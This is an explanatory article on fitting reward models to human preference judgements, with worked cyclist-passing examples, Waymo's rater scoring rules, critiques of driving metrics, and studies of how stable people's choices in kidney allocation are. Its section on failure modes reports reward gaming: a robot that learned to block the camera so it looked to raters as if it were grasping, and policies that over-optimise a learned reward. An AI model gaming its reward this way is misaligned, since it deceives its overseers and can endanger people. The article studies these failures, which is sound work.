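# Learning reward models from human preference judgements for safety-critical decisions

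## What is a reward model, and how is it learned from people's choices?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a behaviour a numerical score. Developers fit it to the judgements of raters, who compare two or more behaviours and say which is better. They then use the scores to train a system, choose among its outputs or grade it. The method spread as a way of training chatbots. Researchers now also apply it to driving, where a wrongly scored manoeuvre can kill someone, and it could in principle rank patients in an emergency department or on a kidney waiting list.

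Such decisions are safety-critical because an error can kill or seriously injure someone, and often can't be undone. The worst cases are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from. Liu and Feng (2022) estimate in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a car as safe as a human driver would have a fatal event about once every 100 million miles. Nearly all recorded driving therefore contains little information about the events that matter most. Liu and Feng point to the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance. Adding crash recordings to the data helps only partly, because a learning system also needs examples of near misses, in which someone's action prevented a crash.

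### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

A policy is the rule or trained network that makes the decisions, mapping each situation to an action or to probabilities over several actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as a car's path over five seconds. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each step. Training adjusts the policy to make the sum of these numbers over the trajectory as high as possible, so errors in the reward function can teach the policy the wrong behaviour.

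Reward functions for driving are hard to get right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward function would have to weigh: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. The people with a stake in those weights, from cyclists to regulators, differ by region. The paper also tested published reward functions for reinforcement learning in driving. Of the nine described in enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination, seven gave the crash a higher total reward.

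Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving no better than leaving the car parked. For all nine functions, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. These were research reward functions, including one for a racing game, so the result doesn't tell us what deployed cars use. It does show how easily competent people can write a reward function that ranks two outcomes in an order they would immediately reject if they saw them side by side.

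People can often tell which of two behaviours is better without being able to state the rule behind the comparison. They can see that the parked car did better, for example, without a formula. A preference label records which of two trajectories a particular rater said was better. Learning a reward means finding a scoring function that would explain many such labels.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a car on a two-lane road catches up with a cyclist. It can pass wide by moving well into the other lane, wait behind until the road widens, or pass close by staying in its own lane. Suppose too that the raters' choices reflect rewards of 1 for passing wide, 0 for waiting and −1 for passing close. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody observes the rewards, only the raters' choices.

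The usual bridge between hidden rewards and visible choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r(A)$ is the reward of A, summed over its steps if A is a trajectory. A large gap in reward makes the choice nearly certain, and a gap of zero makes it a coin toss. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For the cyclist, passing wide beats passing close by 2 points, and $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is 0.88, so the model predicts that 88% of choices will go to the wide pass. Wide beats waiting by only 1 point, which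 gives 73%. (Other models of how people choose start from different assumptions.)

Fitting runs the formula in reverse. The reward model is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to minimise a loss over the $N$ labels collected:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{preferred}_i \succ \text{rejected}_i)$$

Each term is small when the network gave a high probability to the choice the rater made, and large when it did not.

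| Pair | Reward gap | Predicted share for the first | Loss if the rater picks the first | Loss if the rater picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, close | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Wide, wait | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Wait, close | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |

If 100 raters compare the wide pass with waiting and 73 choose the wide pass, the gap that minimises the loss is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. If 88 of 100 choose wide over close, the best gap is $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. Fitting the labels has recovered the spacing of the hidden rewards. But if all 100 choose wide over close, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best value. Developers can limit the learned rewards by penalising large network weights, a method Christiano and colleagues used. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate, however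 far apart two clips are in reward. Under that assumption, the predicted share for the better clip never rises above 95%.

This loss depends only on the differences between rewards, which matters for safety. Rewards of 101, 100 and 99 predict the same choices as 1, 0 and −1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that when raters only compare options within one situation, a developer can add the same amount to every score in that situation without changing any prediction. So a 1 in the cyclist scene and a 1 in a motorway merge need not mean that the two manoeuvres are equally safe, and a rule such as "brake if the score falls below −0.5" has no fixed meaning unless something else anchors the scale.

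The loss also has no term for how serious a mistake is. If one label in 10,000 concerns a lethal case and the model gets it as wrong as the worst entry in the table, the average loss rises by only about 0.0002, which has little effect on training.

### The pipeline

Today's procedure took shape in a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from rankings, mostly in small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots.

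Learning a reward model starts with collecting behaviours for people to compare. A policy acts in a simulator, badly at first, and software cuts its trajectories into clips of one to two seconds. For a car, the clips could also come from recorded drives or from a program that generates alternative paths for the same scene. Raters can see only a tiny fraction of what the policy does, so someone has to decide which pairs of clips to show them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

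Raters then label the pairs. In the 2017 experiments, a rater could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not be compared. The team discarded pairs that could not be compared. Raters took three to five seconds per answer on average. The team asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. On the simulated robots, models that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than models that learned to predict scores, even when the scores were exact.

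Developers then fit the reward model using the loss given above. They hold back some of the labels to measure the model's held-out accuracy, the share of those labels it predicts correctly. Finally, they use the model, which in 2017 meant training the policy to increase its predicted reward. The improved policy produces new behaviours, raters label some of those, and the cycle repeats.

The best-known result was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Training it took about 900 comparisons, which required less than an hour of a rater's time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), called the resulting backflip "a lot less elegant". The method does best on tasks like this, which are easy to recognise but hard to define. Failed backflips were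 also harmless, and the raters could watch as many as they liked.

By 2023 the method had become the central way of adapting large language models to what people want. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained with it. In mathematics and programming, developers have since turned to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that such checks need problems with accessible correct answers, and that learned reward models are used where those are missing. In driving, a simulator can check whether the car hit a cyclist, but somebody has to judge whether it left the cyclist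 enough room.

### Training, selecting and grading

A fitted reward model can be used to train a policy, pick the best of several candidates or grade systems that other people built, and these three uses place very different demands on it.

Training is the most demanding. The usual objective rewards the policy for high scores and charges it for moving away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

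Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the policy near the kind of behaviour on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy under this objective multiplies each option's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

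If a car starts out equally likely to pass wide, wait or pass close, training with $\beta$ at 1 produces a policy that passes wide in 67% of encounters, waits in 24% and still passes close in 9%. Halving $\beta$ cuts the close passes to under 2%. So even with a perfect reward model and perfect training, a policy that samples its actions will sometimes behave dangerously. Lowering $\beta$ makes this rarer but also lets the policy drift further from the cases that raters saw.

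Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges that solution to express a behaviour's reward as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, plus a constant that cancels when two options in the same situation are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only the policy to train, so developers can train it directly on the labels without fitting a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning.

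*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to driving paths. The planner proposed 12 paths per scene, a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) picked the best, and the pick was paired with each of the other 11. People supplied none of these training labels, and human ratings were used only in the evaluation. The Rater Feedback Score, Waymo's measure of how closely a path matches paths that people rated, rose by about 12% over the original planner. This approach needs no separate reward model, but it still depends on the labels, whether they come from people or a model.

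Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without changing the policy. The policy proposes N behaviours, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. Extra candidates bring diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes for language models. The system can also choose only from what the policy proposes, so if all four candidate paths pass the cyclist close, it will carry out a close pass. Even when the candidates include a good one, the reward model may not pick it. In *DriveReward* (2026), a reward model for driving chose among four paths from an existing planner. A perfect selector, which tried all four in the simulator and kept the best, would have improved the planner's benchmark score by 3.0%. The reward model improved it by 0.22%, about a fourteenth as much.

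In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), learned scorers did much better than a rule-based selector at choosing, from 133 paths, the one closest to an expert driver's. Over six seconds, the best scorer's choices were on average about 1.6 metres from the expert's path, compared with 3.8 metres for the rule-based selector and 0.3 metres for the closest path available. But this test measures imitation, which puts hand-written rules about safety and progress at a disadvantage.

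Grading is in one respect the least demanding use of a reward model, because no other system is trained against its scores. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, built a judge that picks the better of two driving plans. It agreed with human choices on 76% of 1,166 test pairs, compared with 41% for a widely used rule-based score. The comparison overstates the learned judge's advantage, because the team deliberately collected scenes in which the rules give poor results, and a single author labelled the whole test set.

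Another problem with the 76% is that each pair compared the path a human driver had taken with an artificial alternative, and by the paper's own counts the labeller chose the human path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. Always choosing the human path would therefore have scored 78%. The training labels also favoured the human path. The team assumed it was better in more than half of the training pairs, and GPT-5 labelled the rest. The judge was not told which path was which, but it may have learned to recognise human driving as much as to assess the situation.

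### Three ways to fail

Casper and colleagues sort the method's problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. This is useful because problems from different sources need different fixes.

The labels may not express the right values. Raters who watch the cyclist scene from above may not realize how narrow the gap feels to the cyclist. Or they may mostly be drivers, who mind waiting more than passing close. If most of them choose the close pass over waiting, a model that fits their choices perfectly will score it higher, and more labels from the same people will reinforce this preference. Something similar happened in the 2017 work, where a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters as if it were grasping. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick lines to the image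 the raters saw, to help them judge depth.

The model may also generalise wrongly from correct labels. Suppose the oncoming lane is empty in every rated clip. A model that had learned only "more sideways distance is better" would fit those labels perfectly, but would also give a high score to a wide pass into the path of a lorry. A model that had learned what the raters care about would fit the labels equally well, so neither the loss nor held-out accuracy on similar clips can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires labels on different cases.

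Finally, optimisation may exploit errors that would otherwise have been harmless. A selector that chooses among four ordinary paths might never encounter the mistake about the oncoming lane, but a policy that practises over millions of simulated encounters will probably find the mistake if exploiting it raises the score. Further training can then raise the learned reward while the driving gets worse, which is known as over-optimisation. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they collected labels only at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endlessly repeating rallies. They fixed this by collecting labels as the policy changed, so that raters saw the strange behaviour and could mark it down. For a car, this works only if a rater sees the strange behaviour before it happens on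 a road.

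## What do raters judge when they score recorded driving?

Raters usually judge driving from recordings, since nobody can stage a near miss for them on a real road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published an unusually full account of how it collects these judgements. Its Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E) is for testing systems that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, showing events that drivers rarely meet, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter.

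Waymo found these segments by running automatic filters over its driving logs. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the driving. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public competition on the data, puts the share at 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.) Most of the filters rely on objects and movements that Waymo's software had detected, so they were less likely to select hazards that the software missed.

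### From a recording to three scored paths

A labeller first watches the whole segment, decides what the car should do and marks the critical moment, which is the earliest frame in which the event is visible on camera. Under the instructions, the car should already have begun to respond in that frame, for example by braking. A planner tested on that frame also receives the car's last four seconds of motion, which may include the start of the response. The labels are therefore little evidence of whether the planner would have noticed the hazard by itself.

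A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these and score each from 0 to 10. One must show appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

Raters can only judge the paths that the generator proposed. The selection rule also means that every scene has an acceptable option, because the best path always scored at least 6. Scenes where every path open to the car would hurt someone don't fit the procedure, although a designer might most want to know people's values in those scenes.

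According to Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page, the company publishes scores for one frame in each of the 479 validation segments but withholds the scores for the 1,505 test segments. The public set therefore holds about 1,400 scored paths, which is very few for learning how a car should behave across all rare driving situations.

### What the scoring rules value

Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient progress. The deductions add up. The table shows the scores for paths with at most one fault of each kind, before any further deduction.

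| Faults in the path | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Needless braking | 9 |
| Needless braking and inefficient progress | 8 |
| A safety fault | 8 |
| A safety fault and a legal fault | 6 |
| All five kinds of fault | 2 |

Read literally, the rules give a score of 8 for one safety fault and deduct as much for two minor faults as for one major fault. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* gives the same deductions as the paper. Both let raters deduct more at their discretion, but only for the severity of combined faults, not for a single grave fault. The safety criterion covers collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions, so the rules as written deduct the same 2 points for a collision as for a near miss.

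In practice, a collision will often come with a late reaction or a broken traffic law, and the rater can then give a lower score. So the literal reading probably overstates how leniently raters treated crashes. This doesn't explain the leniency toward less dramatic faults as well. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a path to count as safe and feasible, yet a path with a safety fault scores 8, and a path that is both unsafe and illegal can score 6.

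Song and colleagues, who built the learned judge DriveCritic, complained that without a public rubric nobody could tell what separates a 7 from an 8. Under the published rules, the difference can be one minor fault, which partly answers the complaint. But a hesitant, inefficient drive and a dangerous one can both score 8, and a reward model fitted to the total score would learn to treat them as equally good.

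Raters use their own judgement to spot faults and to decide, for instance, whether the car needed to brake. Waymo sets the relative weight of safety and efficiency. If the company raised the deduction for a safety fault from 2 points to 5, the "preferences" in the dataset would change even though the raters' judgements had not.

### Scoring a path that nobody rated

A new planner will almost never produce exactly one of the three rated paths. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) handles this by measuring how far the plan is from each of them after three and five seconds. Around each rated path there is a rectangle called a trust region. A plan inside it receives the rater's score $s$ in full, and outside it the score decays:

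$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\; \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's distances from the rated path lengthwise and sideways, and the two $\tau$ values are the permitted distances. At 11 metres per second or more, the permitted distances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds, they are multiplied by a factor that is 0.5 below 1.4 metres per second and rises linearly to 1 at 11. The RFS takes the best result over the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages the two results and applies a floor of 4.

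Take the cyclist from the previous section, and suppose that raters gave the wide pass a 10 and that the car starts at 6.2 metres per second. The scaling factor is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{6.2 - 1.4}{11 - 1.4} = 0.75$$

so the permitted distances at three seconds are 3 metres lengthwise and 0.75 metres sideways. A plan on the same line but 3.6 metres behind has $d = 3.6/3 = 1.2$ and scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or about 6.3, at that moment. If it is 5 metres behind at five seconds, it is within the 5.4 metres allowed and scores 10. Its RFS is the average, about 8.2.

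If the plan keeps the right speed but passes 0.7 metres closer to the cyclist than the rated path, it stays inside both trust regions and scores a perfect 10. Those 0.7 metres could be the difference between a comfortable pass and a frightening one for the cyclist, but the plan gets the score that raters gave to the wider pass. Waymo says it made the lengthwise limits generous because cameras are uncertain about depth. That is fair to a planner that can't measure distance well, but it makes the score less informative about safety margins. The formula also checks the car's position only at three and five seconds.

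The minimum score of 4 hides further differences between plans. A plan that lies 1.4 times the permitted distance from a 10-rated path at both times scores 4, and so does everything further away. In the cyclist scene, that distance is about a metre sideways after three seconds. Xu and colleagues show one plan that turns right where all three rated paths turn left, and another that drives fast through the unrated space between staying in lane and changing lanes. Both score 4, and a plan that mounted the pavement would too.

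Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2026) specify in *SUV*, a paper on a driving planner, that the floor applies only if the plan fails to match any single rated path at both times. Oddly, this can give a collision a higher score than a close pass that raters condemned. Suppose that raters gave the close pass a 2. A plan that matches it scores 2, but a plan that steers another 0.8 metres towards the cyclist, and hits them, leaves the trust region and scores 4, although no rater saw the collision.

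Averaging makes such failures hard to notice. If one plan in a hundred changes from a perfect 10 to a crash that scores 4, the mean falls by only 0.06. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135 as the best published result on the hidden test, which beats the previous best of 8.079 by about the same amount.

### Does a higher score mean better driving?

Xu and colleagues tested the RFS by improving a simple planner in steps that ought to help with rare situations. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained the planner on WOD-E2E, to 7.30 when they gave it more cameras, and to 7.39 when they let it sample several plans. This is encouraging but modest evidence for the RFS, because it depends on each step having improved the driving, and no rater compared the resulting plans.

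Xu and colleagues also compared the RFS with average distance error, which measures how far a plan lies from one reference path. Across 19 competition entries, the two were only mildly related. An entry called WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower RFS than most, and another, HMVLM, showed the reverse pattern. They conclude that distance error is not enough, which seems right, since a plan can differ from the reference and still be good. The disagreement between the two measures doesn't by itself show that the RFS is the better guide to safety.

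Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*. On 151 of the validation scenes, labellers compared a planner's path with the path the recorded car had taken, and said whether the plan added any threat, including a possible future one. They found an added threat in 65% of the plans from a rebuilt version of Poutine, a planner that its original developers had trained to raise the RFS. When the team sorted the scenes into ten bands by RFS, 40% of the plans in the highest band added a threat. In one scene where the plan scored 10, both the plan and the top-rated path failed to yield to a cyclist whom the recorded car had let through.

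The labellers applied a deliberately strict standard, and the 32 kinds of threat include poor-quality driving as well as danger, so these percentages don't mean that the planner would crash in two scenes out of three. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's plans. The bands are also small, averaging about 15 scenes each. The test treats the recorded drive as correct, although Waymo mixes human driving with driving by its own software and doesn't label which is which. When Waymo's raters gave a 10 to a path that failed to yield, they may have missed the danger or thought the car was entitled to go, and the numbers don't show which.

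Sun and colleagues also found that labellers need training. Their three researchers agreed on 79% of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two labellers from outside the project were less consistent and had trouble reconstructing the car's motion from a line drawn on camera images. Two of the researchers had been almost as inconsistent at first, but improved after reading guidance with more examples. Better guidance can make labels more reliable, but it also brings labellers closer to the views of whoever chose the examples.

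### When fixed rules and people disagree

The main alternative to asking raters is to score paths by rule. A widely used rule-based score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced. It starts with four checks: whether the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. The results of these checks multiply a weighted average of five other measures:

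$$\text{EPDMS} = (\text{product of the four checks}) \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

Five terms, each from 0 to 1, reflect the time left before a possible collision ($TTC$), progress along the route ($EP$), lane keeping ($LK$) and comfort ($HC$ and $EC$). A zero on any of the four checks makes the whole score zero, so progress can't make up for causing a crash, whereas Waymo's rubric has no check that zeroes the whole score.

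The weakness of EPDMS is its weighted average. The lane-keeping score drops to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, as it might when giving a cyclist room while passing. If everything else is perfect, the pass scores 14/16, or 0.875. Waiting behind the cyclist and making 70% of the expected progress scores 14.5/16, or 0.906. Waiting therefore scores higher, even when the other lane is clear for half a kilometre and an experienced driver would pass.

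Song and colleagues built the DriveCritic dataset from cases like this. They searched *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark made from recorded driving, for scenes in which the human driver lost points for lane keeping or progress. They paired the human's path with an artificial one that did better on that measure, and added some pairs in which the human kept to the lane and the artificial path did not. The dataset has 5,730 pairs, 4,564 of them for training.

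The paper's main author labelled the test pairs, refining a written guideline along the way and discarding pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The author chose the human's path in 92% of the 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, but in 60% of the 503 that differed only in progress. Because of this gap, the team had GPT-5 label only the 1,938 progress-only training pairs and assumed the answer for the rest. With instructions distilled from the author's guideline, GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of the progress-only test pairs. With the more general prompt that the team used to compare models, it agreed on only 55% of the whole test set. The two figures cover different pairs, but much of the "human preference" here seems to come from the guideline.

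The trained judge reached 76% agreement, but it is given only still images, so it can misread a changing traffic light. Swapping the order of the two paths also changed its answer in 18% of pairs. Discarding the ambiguous pairs probably made its task easier. A judge used in practice would have to score those scenes too, and they may be the ones where careful people disagree.

The 41% agreement for EPDMS may be an underestimate. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the official version doesn't penalize a plan for breaking certain rules, including lane keeping, if the human driver in the same scene broke them too. So human drivers score 100% for lane keeping on NAVSIM's test scenes in their results, but only 87% in Song and colleagues' results, which suggests that the version Song and colleagues used lacked this exemption. Including it would remove the penalty for a sensible swerve from many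 of the pairs that EPDMS got wrong.

"Human preference" means something different in each dataset, and neither includes the judgements of cyclists in the recorded scenes. In WOD-E2E, trained raters apply a company's list of deductions to three computer-generated paths. In DriveCritic, it mostly means one researcher's guideline, which the researcher applied to the test pairs and GPT-5 applied to many of the training pairs.

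### What a replay cannot show

Waymo's raters can move back and forth through the full 20 seconds, with a map and the positions of everyone nearby, and check each path against what other people went on to do. This helps them catch collisions, but it also gives them hindsight that no driver has. Suppose the car brakes for a child at the kerb, and the recording shows that the child never stepped out. A rater who judges by the outcome could take off a point for needless braking, and would see speeding past as efficient even though the child could have stepped out. If such labels are common, a model trained on them will learn to undervalue caution.

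The recording also shows how people reacted to the recorded car, which may have taken a quite different path from the one under review. Suppose the recorded car waited behind the cyclist while a lorry came the other way at a steady speed. On replay, a path that passes the cyclist widely meets the lorry head-on, although in reality the lorry driver might have braked or the cyclist might have pulled over. Replay can also make a path look safer than it is. If the lorry slowed down to let the recorded car pass, a slower path appears to have plenty of room.

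This is the basic limit of open-loop testing, which scores a plan against a fixed recording. In closed-loop testing, the system acts, the scene responds, and the system has to deal with the result. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains that closed-loop testing is the more faithful measure because every scene a driver meets follows from what the driver did before, including mistakes. A small drift that barely lowers an open-loop score can put a car in a situation its planner has never been trained to handle. Closed-loop testing mostly takes place in simulators for safety, and Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop design for WOD-E2E because realistic simulation of the car's sensors was too expensive.

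Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. The first version of NAVSIM has the system plan once, then simulates that plan for a few seconds while nothing else in the scene reacts to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop. The second version adds artificial views from places the first plan might have taken the car, and tests a new plan from there. Such scores can predict closed-loop results better than distance errors do, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that the two kinds of test still sometimes rank systems differently.

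Waymo's team checked the RFS in a simulator for the supplement to *WOD-E2E*. They moved the car along RFS-rated paths while simulated road users reacted to it, and measured collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar outcomes. The best path by RFS was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the best path by average distance error. This is the best evidence that judgements of recorded driving still hold when other road users react to the car. But the car followed a fixed path, so it never had to recover from its own errors. The outcomes also included leaving the road, which can be the right response to an emergency, according to the same supplement.

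Simulated road users are another source of doubt, because someone has to decide how they behave. Sun and colleagues warn that in some simulators, other road users effectively always yield. A planner that accelerates when it should give way can then avoid a collision and be scored as if the manoeuvre were safe.

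## Do choices between cases reveal the values people hold?

A reward model fitted to a rater's preference labels is useful only if the rater would make the same choices a week later, and if those choices reflect the rater's values rather than the wording of the question or the time of day. Researchers have tested this closely in kidney allocation, where they can describe a patient in a few lines and repeat the same question days later.

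### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in how many years of life they stood to gain, how many elderly relatives depended on them, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards and how obese they were. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results come from 19 of the 30 people recruited for one study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the other, who each gave at least 300 answers.

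On pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, raters went against their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. On pairs that divided the group, they did so about 10 to 18% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 10 to 14% according to its tables. Only 5 of the 52 raters in the larger study answered all six pairs the same way every time.

These people went against their more frequent answer 14% of the time, compared with about 41% for a rater who tossed a coin over 20 presentations of a pair. Still, if a rater picks one patient 86% of the time, two of that rater's answers taken at random will contradict each other about 24% of the time. Even a perfect model of the rater could predict only 86% of the answers to that pair, which limits the held-out accuracy achievable on hard cases.

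Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. In the larger study, a window asked raters to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that broke with a rater's usual choice also took longer, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's answers and found that, on the divisive pairs, raters switched more often when the two patients' scores were close. This complicates reward learning, because close calls contain the most information about how a person trades one consideration against another.

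Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were trained on all their sessions, which made them less erratic than models trained on 60 answers. Even for a simulated rater who followed one strict rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. The remaining gap between 89% and 80% could come from noisy answers as easily as from changed principles.

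### Error or learning?

A developer would want to average out noise in people's answers but follow a real change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in a larger group, the 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often on harder pairs. The team fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and tracked how its weights changed.

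The 147 people with the steadiest answers and models simplified over time, relying more on the feature they already cared about most. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unsteady continued to use many features but kept changing how much each one mattered.

Suppose a rater starts by weighing years of life gained, dependents and waiting time, but by the fifth session looks only at years gained. A developer should trust the early answers if the rater was getting tired, but the later answers are better if the rater had worked out what matters after seeing 240 cases. The two explanations lead to different allocations, even though the labels are identical. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

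The unsteady group is hard to interpret. The team split raters at the median, so about half would count as unsteady on each measure whatever the overall level. Random answers also make a person's fitted weights change when their values haven't, and steadiness in answers correlated with steadiness in models (0.65). Some of the unsteady raters may simply have been answering quickly, since they took less time than those whose answers varied but whose models stayed the same.

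Whatever the cause, the models made more errors on the unsteady group. A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for that group than for the steady one. In three of four tests on the unsteady group, errors also grew as the questions got further from the session used for training. The study covered about two weeks, while a hospital or a carmaker might use a reward model for years.

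### Reading about a case and watching it

People's answers can also depend on whether they read about a case or act in it in virtual reality. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Francis and colleagues built a virtual reality version in 2016. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, reports that 63% of people pushed the man in the second of the 2016 study's two experiments, while 10% endorsed pushing in the written version. Later experiments found smaller gaps, such as 53% against 18% in one and 43% against 31% in another.

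Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) found that the way a traffic dilemma was presented had almost no effect on people's choices. Participants saw dilemmas as text or as naturalistic scenes, on a desktop screen or in a headset. In every format, they mostly preferred to spare the young over the old, as did respondents to the Moral Machine, a large online survey of crash dilemmas.

Part of the explanation is probably that Francis and colleagues changed the question along with the format. Participants who read the dilemma said whether pushing was acceptable and whether they would do it, while those wearing headsets had ten seconds to push or not. The structure of the choice may matter too. In a traffic dilemma, both options involve steering into someone. If a headset makes that feel worse, it does so for both options, and a comparison depends only on the difference between them. On the footbridge,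 one option is to shove a man to his death and the other is to stand still, so a change in how shoving feels affects only one option.

This account is a conjecture, and the psychology is unsettled. When a later team made the five deaths in virtual reality more vivid, people pushed about as often as before. This is evidence against one popular explanation, that virtual reality affects people's choices by making the deaths more vivid.

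In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary driving. They had 457 professional ethicists either read short stories or watch animated versions. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and either stops or speeds up at a yellow light. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. The ethicists rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was. The table shows how much each feature changed the rating.

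| Change in the story | Effect in text | Effect in video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +2.0 | +0.1 |

The differences are large enough to reverse a preference between a driver who speeds through the light without consequences and one who stops but has a minor collision. If the effects simply add up, readers would rate the speeding driver about 3.3 points higher, and viewers would rate the one who stops about 1.5 points higher. Whether an ethicist favoured virtue, duty or good consequences as a moral theory made no detectable difference.

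These results are compatible with the stable preferences found in traffic dilemmas. Whether someone is young or old is obvious in any format, but people have to infer a person's character, or how bad a minor collision is, from what the text or animation emphasises. Watching an abusive parent may be more upsetting than reading that a parent is abusive, and a small bump may look trivial on screen. So the two groups may have been judging somewhat different events.

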